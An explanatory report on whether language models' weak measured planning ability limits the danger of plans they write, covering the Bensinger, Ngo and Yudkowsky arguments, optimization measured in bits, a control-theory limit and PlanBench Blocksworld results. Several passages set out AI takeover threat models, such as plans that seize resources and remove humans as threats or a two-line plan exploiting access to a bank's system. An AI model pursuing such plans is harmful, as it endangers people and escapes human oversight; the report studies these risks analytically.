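# Language models' measured planning ability as a limit on the optimization their plans can carry

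## What is the argument that weak planning keeps generated plans safe?

Large language models are not planning programs, but when asked they will write a plan, a sequence of actions meant to reach a goal, for almost anything. Researchers have been measuring how good those plans are since 2022, and the first results were poor. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI hold that the danger of a powerful system lies in the plans it produces, whoever or whatever carries them out. If they are right, and if language models plan badly, then the plans these models write should be fairly harmless for now. This report calls that inference the ceiling argument, because it treats low planning scores as a ceiling on what a generated plan can bring about.

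### The random-plan claim

In April 2023, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Bensinger argues that the danger from AI that can do science and engineering across the board lies in plans themselves, rather than in something murky about agency or self-awareness. He uses "plan" to mean any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a state that is hard enough to reach. He counts thoughts and text outputs as actions, so his claim also covers a system that only writes.

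Bensinger supports this with a thought experiment. In it, someone draws a plan at random from all the plans that can be written in some existing formal language, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. They know only that carrying out the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond present human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain that runs at high speed. Bensinger thinks that pressing a button to execute the plan would very probably kill everybody.

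Bensinger argues that succeeding at such a task usually means acquiring a great deal of knowledge and technology on the way, enough to do plenty of other dangerous things. For almost any goal, a plan is also more likely to work if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats. These steps are usually called convergent instrumental strategies, and they put people at risk. People's bodies, and the food, water, air and sunlight they live on, are resources that a plan could use for something else, and people are a threat because they might build a rival AI with a different plan. Bensinger accepts that some plans would reach the goal and leave everyone alive, but he thinks they are a small minority.

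In another note to the MIRI essay, he concedes that a random draw is not a particularly good approximation of machine learning. He uses it to explain that people are relaxed about plans in ordinary life because the plans are weak, or because humans devised them, or both. Machine-learning systems do not have human minds, he writes, and they "won't stay weak indefinitely". The ceiling argument starts from the same observation about weakness and relies on it only while it remains true.

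In the LessWrong comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, one reader accepted that a random successful plan would be catastrophic but found the argument close to circular. The reader expected that the likeliest short plans would hardly describe a route to brain emulation at all. They would amount to "run this program on your computers, then do what it says", and the program would turn into an extremely capable AI that did the rest. The standard weighting supports this expectation. Each extra binary digit halves a plan's chance of coming up, so a plan that is a hundred digits shorter is about 10³⁰ times as likely, and a plan that leaves the details for later will nearly always beat one that spells them out. The steering then happens after someone presses the button, in whatever executes the plan, rather than in the plan itself. In that case, the thought experiment amounts to the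 claim that a very powerful AI would be dangerous, which is what it was meant to show.

Bensinger replied that the extra step helps explain how a random plan destroys the world and does not make the argument circular. He also had a practical reason for talking about action sequences instead of programs. People who picture a dangerous program tend to think of a caged lion and suppose that it is safe if it has no means of acting. Thinking about action sequences makes it less tempting to believe that the problem goes away if the AI only recommends plans, because the people who follow the recommendation execute the sequence. This is a fair point about recommendations, but it does not refute the reader's observation. A one-line plan can still start a catastrophe if whatever executes it is powerful enough, and in that case the plan's contents are a poor guide to the danger.

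Another reader in the same thread doubted that lethal plans would dominate. A complete scheme for taking over the world may well be longer than a modest scheme that also works, so a preference for short plans would favor the modest one. Lethal plans become more likely than modest ones if the draw also favors a high probability of success, but that assumes an AI that maximizes this probability instead of stopping at the first plan that looks good enough.

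Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the origins of power-seeking in AI systems, turned this worry into a general objection in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). Any claim about "most plans" needs a rule for sampling plans, and that rule already assumes something about how the AI chooses. The world determines which outcomes are available and how much chance of success a planner gives up by keeping to safe plans, but whether it accepts that loss depends on the planner. Turner leaves open the weaker conjecture that training hard for success tends to produce planners that pick dangerous plans because such plans are so common.

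A commenter answered Turner with an analogy from physics. Two containers of gas stand side by side with an open sliding door between them. Hardly any arrangement of the particles puts more than 55% of them on one side. This explains why a person who shuts the door will not trap more than 55%, even though a device that tracked every particle and moved the door fast enough could. The commenter did not insist that AI planners resemble the person at the door. That would take further argument, which neither of them supplied. Turner's objection does establish that the planner matters, which is a good reason to test some planners.

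### Planners that only write

A language model can write a plan without carrying it out, and it is natural to look for safety in that difference. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued about this in September 2021, in a long written conversation that MIRI later published. Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to be lethal, and Ngo is less pessimistic.

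Ngo suggested that a system that solves intellectual problems seems less dangerous than one that achieves outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that "every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world," and that labeling the code "intellectual problems" doesn't change what the output causes. Ngo then based his distinction on agency, by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. Systems that learn mainly by making predictions might lack much of the mental machinery people use to pursue goals, so he found it plausible that AIs could understand the world much better than humans do and still be "significantly less agentic". He cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could manage a range of reasoning tasks without showing much agency.

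He also imagined a system that learns to do scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It reads the data very well but forgets what it is doing if left running for a month. The ceiling argument assumes a similar system, with plenty of knowledge but little ability to string actions together towards a distant goal. Yudkowsky did not dispute the description of GPT-3, which he attributed to a mass of memorized shallow patterns, but he disagreed that the gap between knowledge and planning would last. He thought that systems that become sufficiently superhuman at a useful task are very liable to generalize to much else, including world takeover.

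Three days later Ngo described a system that makes far better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what would make this safe. If a superintelligence designed nanomachines, he saw no obvious difference between it sending the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself and people retyping them into an email. Ngo then narrowed the case to a planner that works on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be noticeably less dangerous, but said it would still be dangerous because anyone could give it the real situation as its next hypothetical without changing its insides. He said the danger came from "the structure of planning".

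Ngo next suggested a planner that outputs only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky replied that he could build a perfectly safe one immediately, a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" Producing that plan takes no work because it leaves every hard decision to Ngo. A useful high-level plan would be one that people could not easily think of themselves, and to find it the system would have to understand and work through many complicated things about the world. Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from how much work the planner has to do. His example and the LessWrong reader's "run this program" are both almost empty plans that leave all the steering to the executor.

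Neither man said how hard a task must be before its plans become dangerous. In early 2022, the LessWrong writer Raemon took up the argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In Wentworth's version, a list ranks all possible plans for curing cancer by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources in ways unfriendly to human values, and an "oracle" AI that only answers questions has to choose from the same list. Reading the plans before using them would not help much, since a reader may fail to recognize the bad ones and would have to read a great many to find a good one.

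Ngo replied in the comments that the argument has the same structure if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", yet chess programs are harmless. He guessed that the argument also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, then still an open problem, but he was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. Between these he listed founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer and taking over the United States, and asked what determines whether the argument holds for each. The replies offered intuitions about a task's difficulty and how entangled it is with the real world, but no threshold.

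### The ceiling argument

In the ceiling argument below, "steering" means plan-carried optimization, the push towards hard-to-reach outcomes that a plan already contains when its planner hands it over.

1. A generated plan is dangerous only if carrying it out would bring the world into a state that is hard to reach.
2. A plan carries no more steering than its planner can put into it.
3. Tests show that language models are weak planners.
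4. So the plans that present language models write carry little steering, and little danger.

This argument is a reconstruction, because none of the writers above sets it out in these steps. Who has drawn safety conclusions from weak planning is a separate question.

Premise 1 needs a scale for "hard to reach", and the usual proposal is to measure optimization in bits. The premise also narrows the argument, because plenty of harm, such as deleting a company's database, is easy to reach without a clever plan. At best, the ceiling argument could rule out only the large and difficult kind of harm that Bensinger and Yudkowsky have in mind.

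Premise 2 depends on what counts as the planner, though it looks almost like a truism. Bensinger's thought experiment is a counterexample if the planner is only whatever proposes the plan, because the random draw has no planning ability and all of the steering comes from the condition that the plan must succeed. A language model that proposes plans badly, paired with a checker that discards the failures, is a similar arrangement that could be used in practice. It works only if the model proposes good plans often enough, so the premise depends on how much outside checkers add to what a model writes. It also matters how much of an agent's success comes from the plan and how much from carrying it out, since a capable executor can make up for a thin plan. Another open question is whether an unpredictable world limits how much steering a long plan can hold, which would cap strong planners as well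 as weak ones.

Premise 3 is the empirical one and the most likely to go out of date. It depends on the early tests, on how well newer reasoning models do on formal tasks, and on whether their gains carry over to tasks in ordinary language. Even if all three premises hold, drawing the conclusion requires treating a test score as an upper limit. An upper limit has to cover the best plan the model could produce for anyone, but a test score is an average over tasks the testers picked.

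### Planning with three blocks

The tests behind premise 3 use terms from classical planning, the simplest form of planning, in which every action has a certain outcome. Its standard toy example is Blocksworld, one of the first two domains that *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) used to test language models. In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, unstack it from another block, put it down on the table, or stack it on another block. To take a block, the hand must be empty and the block must be clear, meaning that nothing sits on top of it.

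Suppose there are three blocks, with C on top of A, and both A and B on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

| Step | Action | What must hold first | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear; hand empty | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear; hand empty | Hand holds B; A and C on the table |
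| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B; C is clear | B on C; A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear; hand empty | Hand holds A; B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A; B is clear | A on B, B on C |

A *state* is the full set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "C is on A" and "the hand is empty". An *action* changes the state. Its *preconditions*, in the third column, are the facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and its effects are the facts that it makes true or false. The *goal* is the set of facts that must be true at the end. Researchers write all this down in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. In that notation the stacking action looks roughly like this:

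```
(:action stack
  :parameters   (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect       (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty)
                     (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The question marks stand for blocks, so one description covers every pair. A *classical planner*, such as the program LAMA, takes the actions, a starting state and a goal, and searches for a plan without any language model.

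*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning task as Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state and G the set of goal states. The function γ gives the state that results from taking an action in a state, and is undefined where the action's preconditions fail. A plan is a list of actions a₁, …, a_T. It is executable if every step s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) is defined, and *valid* if it is executable and its last state, s_T, is in G.

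Here, an *optimal* plan is a valid plan with the fewest possible actions. The plan in the table is optimal. A and B have to move to reach their places, C has to move because it sits on A, and each move takes two actions, so any valid plan needs at least six. A planner that goes straight for "A on B" gets there in four actions but leaves B underneath A. If it writes "pick up B" next, the plan is invalid, since B is no longer clear. If it takes A off again and starts over, it finishes in ten actions, which is valid but not optimal. Starting with "B on C" is no better, because it leaves A under two blocks. This problem is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who first described it. It exposed a weakness in early-1970s planning programs that worked on one part of a goal at a time.

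Language models also write valid but wasteful plans. In an example from Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had to put an orange block on a red one. A yellow block sat on the orange block, and the red block sat on a blue one. GPT-4 moved the yellow block out of the way, as it needed to, but then also moved the red block to the table before stacking the orange block on it. Moving the red block was unnecessary because nothing was on top of it. The plan took six actions when four would have been enough. It still passed because the test checked only validity; the benchmark has a separate test for optimal plans.

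In these examples, the *planner* is whatever writes the list of actions, and the *executor* is whatever moves the blocks. They can be the same system. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call a system an offline planner if it reads a description of the task and returns a complete plan or declares that no plan exists. An online agent acts step by step in a simulated world and can check the current state between actions. In their experiments, a single impossible action ends the agent's attempt.

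A *verifier* is a procedure outside the language model that checks the plan. For Blocksworld it can be a small program that starts from the first state, tests each action's preconditions in turn, updates the facts and compares the last state with the goal. Valmeekam and colleagues had software turn the model's sentences back into formal actions before checking them, and counted an answer as wrong if the software could not extract a plan from it. A verifier is sound if it never accepts an invalid plan. A second language model used to check the plan is not a sound verifier, because it can accept an invalid plan.

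Valmeekam and colleagues first tested GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3, which answered more or less directly. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, so it can try the move that traps B, detect the problem and backtrack. An early example is OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. In a 2026 review, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues describe reasoning models as markedly better planners that remained unreliable on larger problems and on problems whose familiar names the testers had disguised. Premise 3 is therefore less well supported than it was when the first PlanBench results came out.

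A planning score is usually the share of tasks for which the verifier accepts the model's plan, and it does not measure how remote the goals were. Three blocks can stand on a table in only thirteen arrangements, so a correct plan for the tower selects one possibility in thirteen. A model could get every such task right without coming near the states that Bensinger is worried about.

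## How can the optimization in a plan be measured?

The usual measure of optimization comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He treats optimization as hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities, and he measures how small the target is. In Blocksworld this method gives exact values, which show that a plan can score very highly without being clever or dangerous.

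### Counting in bits

The measure needs a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them, from worst to best, by whatever the optimizer prefers. Yudkowsky takes the outcome that actually happened, x, and works out what share of all the outcomes are at least as good. He then converts the share into bits:

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes)

Each extra bit of optimization halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Out of eight outcomes, the best scores 3 bits and the second best scores 2, because two of the eight are at least that good. An outcome in the best millionth scores about 20 bits. A few bits can be gained without planning, since picking the best of 1,024 random outcomes is worth about 10 bits. This is why sorting through many candidate plans can add optimization.

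Yudkowsky also describes the score as a degree of surprise, or how unlikely such a good result would be without an optimizer. The score therefore depends on a baseline, the probability of each outcome without an optimizer, as well as on the ranking and on what counts as an outcome. Plain counting treats every outcome as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post that compares several versions of the measure, instead uses a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. An action with uncertain results then gets the average score of its possible outcomes.

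For most real problems, Yudkowsky does not expect anyone to calculate exact scores. He offers the measure as an ideal that practical methods can approximate.

### Scores for Blocksworld plans

Blocksworld is simple enough that its possible arrangements can be counted. *State-Space Search*, a set of lecture slides (Seipp, 2022), lists the number of arrangements for up to 18 blocks when the hand is empty. The bit scores below are a new calculation from those counts, not published figures. They measure the optimization in reaching one exact arrangement if all arrangements are equally likely.

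| Blocks | Arrangements | Bits for one exact arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 501 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 25.8 |
| 18 | 588,633,468,315,403,843 | 59.0 |
| 477 | about 10¹⁰⁸⁸ | about 3,600 |

The last row is included because Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested language models on Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Seipp's list stops at 18 blocks, so this row needs a formula. The number of ways to stand n blocks in k towers is (n!/k!) × C(n−1, k−1). The blocks can be lined up in n! orders, and each line can be cut into k towers in C(n−1, k−1) ways. We divide by k! because the order of the towers on the table doesn't matter. For three blocks, this gives 6 arrangements with one tower, 6 with two towers and 1 with three, or 13 in total. For 477 blocks, the sum over all possible numbers of towers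 has more than a thousand digits.

These scores assume that the goal fixes the place of every block, but a PDDL goal may mention only a few. Suppose there are ten blocks and the goal is just "A on B". If we count A and B as a single block, 4,596,553 arrangements satisfy the goal, or about 1 in 13 of all arrangements. Reaching it therefore scores 3.7 bits instead of 25.8, about the same as building one exact tower out of three blocks.

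The choice of baseline can matter even more. The next table, also a new calculation, gives scores for the six-action plan that solves the Sussman anomaly, ending with block A on B and B on C.

| What the plan competes with | Share that does as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All arrangements with the hand empty | 1 in 13 | 3.7 |
| The same, plus those with a block in the hand | 1 in 22 | 4.5 |
| The blocks after a long run of random legal moves | 1 in 30 | 4.9 |
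| All six-action lists that are possible from the start | 1 in 142 | 7.1 |
| All six-action lists, possible or not | 1 in 34,012,224 | 25.0 |
| The blocks if nobody touches them | none | no finite score |

Random moves rarely produce a full tower because only one legal move leads into it, whereas six lead to having all three blocks on the table. The two rows with lists of actions follow a suggestion in Yudkowsky's essay to score a plan, rather than its outcome, by how improbably good it is among all possible plans. About 18 of the 25 bits in the larger comparison come from writing a list that can be carried out at all. The plan and the final tower are the same in every row, so the number of bits in a plan means little without the baseline.

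### Target size, search difficulty and stakes

A plan's score in bits of optimization measures the size of its target, not how much the outcome matters. A plan that puts 477 blocks into one prescribed arrangement scores about 3,600 bits and harms nobody. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models have produced valid plans for Blocksworld tasks of that size. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, a single switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Someone who forces the switch to "saved" without knowing how it is set has performed one bit of optimization.

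A plan's score in bits also doesn't measure how hard the plan is to find. A simple method described in Seipp's slides solves any Blocksworld task in time proportional to the number of blocks. It takes every tower apart and then builds the towers the goal requires. *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* (Slaney and Thiebaux, 1996) reports similarly simple, fast programs that handled ten thousand blocks in a second. By the same arithmetic as before, one exact arrangement of ten thousand blocks is worth about 119,000 bits, so these programs produced plans with very high scores while doing hardly any search.

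Finding the shortest plan is much harder. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of blocks grows. Slaney and Thiébaux's project web page, *Blocks World*, offers a program that finds optimal plans for up to about 150 blocks, or about 900 bits. But a score based on outcomes gives a wasteful plan the same credit as an optimal one, because both leave the blocks in the same arrangement.

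Language models use the easy method too. Corrêa and his coauthors read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that in Blocksworld it often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch. A model that does this with hundreds of blocks has to keep track of many facts without error, which is an achievement, but it doesn't search through 10¹⁰⁸⁸ arrangements. By comparison, a random 50-bit password is a far smaller target, but someone who can only guess will need about 560 trillion attempts on average.

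Difficulty also depends on the planner. In many of the tasks that Bohnet and colleagues set, no tower held more than one of the blocks that the goal mentioned. A simple procedure then gives the shortest plan. The planner moves every block that covers a goal block to the table, then stacks the goal blocks on the bottom one, which stays in place. Each block moved takes two actions. A planner that uses this procedure finds an optimal plan without searching, while a general-purpose optimal planner exceeded its 60-second limit on every task.

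Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay raised this problem in 2008. One imagined a landscape in which higher points are better. Climbing the only hill seems less impressive than finding the highest of many peaks, even if the two summits are equally rare. Yudkowsky answered that this was a question about effort, which he was not trying to measure, because a problem that one kind of search cannot solve may be trivial for another. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* later made the same point with two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far higher.

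The same commenter considered whether a better baseline would help, one that makes tacos less probable in a desert, where they are harder to get than in Berkeley. But setting those probabilities requires working out what makes a task hard, which the measure was supposed to provide.

The ceiling argument has to distinguish the size of a plan's target, the difficulty of the search and the stakes. These are easy to conflate in Bensinger's example of a plan for fast brain emulation, where the target is tiny, the search is very hard and the stakes are enormous. Poor planning scores show that a model failed to find certain plans, which is evidence about search, but the danger depends on the stakes. A count of bits does not connect search to stakes, and no particular number of bits marks the point at which plans become dangerous.

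### Attempts to include how much better an outcome is

A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. Utilities, which are numbers that express how much an agent values each outcome, could supply this information. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines several measures based on utilities and finds a fault in each, with the underlying cause being that utilities have no natural zero or unit. Doubling all of them, or adding ten to each, changes none of the agent's choices, so it shouldn't change the amount of optimization either.

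One proposal subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every outcome's utility, then calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Rescaling the utilities does not change this share, but adding an even worse outcome to the list can, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

Wentworth has a version based on description length. He turns utilities into a probability distribution by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. An agent that maximizes expected utility then also minimizes the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code designed for that distribution. But the number of bits one action saves over another is just its extra expected utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the bits saved. The post ends without a measure that meets all its requirements.

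### How much does looking help?

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, offers a way to measure steering without any ranking, by how much uncertainty about a system's state a controller removes. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved a limit on how much more uncertainty a controller can remove by observing the system first. They published an earlier version in 2000 as *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*.

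Let X be the state before the controller acts, A the action and Y the state afterwards. The uncertainty about X is its entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). This comes to log₂ N bits if there are N equally likely states, and to zero if the state is certain. The controller's achievement is the reduction ΔH = H(X) − H(Y). A *blind* controller chooses its action without any information about X, and a *sighted* one can let the action depend on X. The mutual information I(X;A) is the number of bits that someone would learn about X, on average, by being told A. It is zero for a blind controller. The theorem is

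ΔH ≤ ΔH(max blind) + I(X;A)

where ΔH(max blind) is the largest reduction that any blind action can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of information about the state is therefore worth at most one extra bit of control.

In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, the system is a single bit that the controller can flip or leave alone. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, flipping it without looking leaves it just as uncertain. A controller that can see the bit flips it only when it is 1, so the result is always 0. It has used one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty, which is the most the limit allows.

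Information usually yields less than that. *Proof Explained*, a LessWrong guide to the theorem, describes a game in which a computer secretly picks a string of five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely. The player then enters a string. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

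A blind player can do no better than enter a fixed string such as 11111. The output is then 00000 whenever the computer picked 00000 or 11111, which happens 2 times in 32. The other 30 strings still come out 1 time in 32 each, so the entropy of the output is (2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5 ≈ 4.94 bits, barely below the original 5. A player who sees the first digit can copy it and fill in the rest with ones, which doubles the chance of a match. Each further digit the player sees doubles it again.

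| Digits seen | Chance that the output is 00000 | Entropy of the output (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 in 32 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 3 in 32 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 5 in 32 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 9 in 32 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 17 in 32 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 32 in 32 | 0 |

In this game ΔH(max blind) is 1 bit. A blind player achieves it when the computer's string is always either 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, because entering 11111 then makes the output certain. For a player who sees four digits, the theorem allows a reduction of up to 5 bits, but the actual reduction is 2.17. Most of the value comes from the last digit, because knowing part of a combination isn't much use when the lock opens only for the whole combination.

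The proof starts with the occasions on which a sighted player chooses a particular action a. On those occasions, the player acts like a blind player who always chooses a, but starts from a selected group of states. A blind player cannot remove more than ΔH(max blind) of entropy from any starting distribution, including this one, so H(Y|a) ≥ H(X|a) − ΔH(max blind). Averaging over the actions gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − ΔH(max blind). Not knowing the action cannot make the result more predictable on average, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). Therefore, H(X) − H(Y) is at most H(X) − H(X|A) + ΔH(max blind), where H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information between X and A.

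Entropy is an incomplete measure of steering because it leaves out preferences. A controller that reliably builds the wrong tower removes as much uncertainty as one that reliably builds the right tower. *Proof Explained* lists a version of the theorem for expected utility as future work.

### A plan fixed in advance

Engineers call blind control "open-loop" and sighted control "closed-loop". A written plan falls between the two. The planner may have studied the starting state closely, but an executor that follows the plan exactly uses no new information. The theorem covers a single step, and a fixed list of actions can count as one large step because the planner chooses the whole list at once. I(X;A) is then the information the list contains about the state of the world when execution begins, and it cannot exceed the information the planner had about that state when writing the plan.

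That information can go out of date. Suppose a planner reads Touchette and Lloyd's single bit correctly and writes "flip it" or "leave it", but the bit has a 10% chance of changing before anyone acts. The plan then removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty instead of 1. Touchette and Lloyd do the equivalent calculation for a sensor that misreads the bit. They add that an open-loop controller cannot compensate for disturbances that arrive while it is acting. In a chaotic world, small gaps in the planner's knowledge grow with time, which could restrict long plans in particular.

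Fixed plans can still be powerful, because ΔH(max blind) can be very large. For example, ten blocks might start in an unknown arrangement, with an executor that skips any impossible action. A plan could go through all 90 ordered pairs of blocks, trying each time to unstack the first block from the second and put it on the table. Each pass through the pairs takes at least one block off every tower, so nine passes leave all ten blocks on the table whatever the starting arrangement. Another 18 actions build the tower that the goal requires. These 1,638 actions remove all 25.8 bits of uncertainty without any observation. The plan would fail a planning test, because a valid plan has to fit the given starting arrangement, and the planner has to read the description to write one.

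The theorem does not extend neatly to an agent that keeps observing as it acts and can use new information at every step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the multi-step version as very weak. It guarantees only that, for some strategy, the advantage over blind control is no greater than the total information gathered over all the steps, and other strategies may exceed that limit.

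### How 50 bits can unlock a million

Wentworth once conjectured that observing N extra bits lets a system perform at most N extra bits of optimization. He measured optimization by giving the system a random goal and counting how many bits of the goal an onlooker could work out from the result. A counterexample convinced him it was false. In it, a channel can carry a million-bit message if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password, but outputs zeros if the password is wrong.

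A sender who doesn't know the 50-bit password has a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so on average about a billionth of a bit of the million-bit message gets through. A sender who has seen the password delivers the whole message, so 50 bits of observation allow a million bits of optimization.

This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd, who measure entropy reduction. A locked channel almost certainly outputs zeros, so its output is already predictable, and the password can reduce its entropy by almost nothing. But the password lets its holder choose between 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs.

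The theorem also holds in a version of the example where predictability does change. Suppose the million bits start out random, and the right password lets a user overwrite them with a fixed message. Someone who knows the password removes a million bits of uncertainty after observing only 50. But ΔH(max blind) is also a million bits, because it is the maximum over all starting distributions, including one where the password is the string that a blind user always enters. The theorem therefore allows a reduction of up to 1,000,050 bits, and the user's million is within that limit.

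In both versions, most of the power belongs to the channel, and the password only gives access to it. Real plans can work the same way. A two-line plan that includes the password to a bank's payment system could move more money than a long and ingenious plan without it, and writing those two lines takes almost no planning ability. The second premise of the ceiling argument is that a plan carries no more steering than its planner can put into it. This limits what a plan can bring about only if no such passwords exist or the planner has none of them.

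## Why did early tests conclude that language models could not plan?

The third premise of the ceiling argument, that language models are weak planners, rests largely on the work of Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. Kambhampati (2024) recalls in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that most claims about the reasoning of language models were still anecdotal in the summer of 2022. That summer, his group gave GPT-3 problems like those in the International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planners, and GPT-3 did badly. The group tested newer models for the next two years and continued to conclude that language models could not plan.

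### How PlanBench works

Valmeekam and colleagues built the PlanBench benchmark for these tests. Each domain needs a PDDL description of the actions, a program that generates random problems, and templates that translate between formal statements and English. PlanBench uses two existing programs, the classical planner Fast Downward to produce correct plans and the verifier VAL to check the model's answers.

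Human graders tend to accept plans that VAL would reject. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that many papers crediting language models with planning mistook general knowledge about plans for executable plans. For instance, a model can produce a sensible-looking wedding plan, and nobody checks whether each step is possible when it is reached.

A PlanBench prompt explains the rules in English, usually gives a solved example, and ends with a new problem. The 600 problems in the main Blocksworld set use three to five colored blocks and take 2 to 16 actions to solve. In a second domain, Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between cities. The benchmark also covers skills related to writing plans, such as checking a plan or repairing one when something unexpected happens. The table shows how often GPT-4 and InstructGPT-3, a version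 of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, succeeded in Blocksworld.

| What the model has to do | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a valid plan | 34% | 7% |
| Write a cheapest plan | 33% | 6% |
| Judge whether a plan works and, if not, identify a fault | 59% | 12% |
| Predict the state after a list of actions | 32% | 1% |
| Write a new plan after an unexpected change | 48% | 7% |
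| Extend a repeating pattern from an example plan | 28% | 10% |
| Reuse the first part of an example plan | 65% | 17% |
| Solve the example again with its goals in a different order | 77% | 78% |
| Solve the example again with only part of its goal | 87% | 78% |
| Solve the example again with its goal stated more fully | 58% | 61% |

The high scores near the bottom are weak evidence of planning. The example's plan still works if only the order of the goals changes or the new goal is part of the old one, so a model can pass by copying it. InstructGPT-3 passed 78% of those tests but wrote a valid plan of its own only 7% of the time.

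GPT-4's 32% score on predicting states is more informative because that task involves no choices. The model gets a starting state and a list of valid actions, and only has to work out where the blocks end up. A planner that often gets this wrong will also have trouble knowing which actions are valid halfway through its own plan. Some of GPT-4's planning failures may therefore have come from losing track of the blocks rather than from poor search. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports the same weakness in its Blocksworld experiments.

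People find these problems fairly easy. In a companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave each of 50 volunteers one of the 600 problems. Of the volunteers, 39 wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were also optimal, although nobody had asked for optimal plans. On the full set, the original GPT-3 solved 6 problems, GPT-3.5 solved 37 and GPT-4 solved 206. Further training on a thousand solved Blocksworld problems raised GPT-3's score to 122. GPT-4 did worse on Logistics, where it solved only 28 of 200 problems.

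### The same puzzles under other names

GPT-4 might have improved because it was searching for plans, or because it had become better at recalling and adapting plans from its training text. Kambhampati compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

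To separate the two explanations, the group renamed everything in Blocksworld and left its structure alone. Drew McDermott had introduced the same trick at the planning competition in 1998, to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowing a domain in advance. In one version, Mystery Blocksworld, the new names are misleading English words. Picking up a block becomes "attack":

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
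|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up A | Attack A |
| What must hold first | A is clear; A is on the table; the hand is empty | Province A; planet A; harmony |
| What becomes true | The hand holds A | Pain A |
| What stops being true | A is clear; A is on the table; the hand is empty | Province A; planet A; harmony |

PlanBench includes a disguised copy of the puzzle in which GPT-4 needlessly moved the red block. In this version, "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "pick up" becomes "attack", "stack" becomes "overcome", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The solution is to feast D from C, succumb D, attack C and overcome C from A. The prompt states all the rules, so a classical planner solves this version just as it solved the original. Another version replaces the names with random strings.

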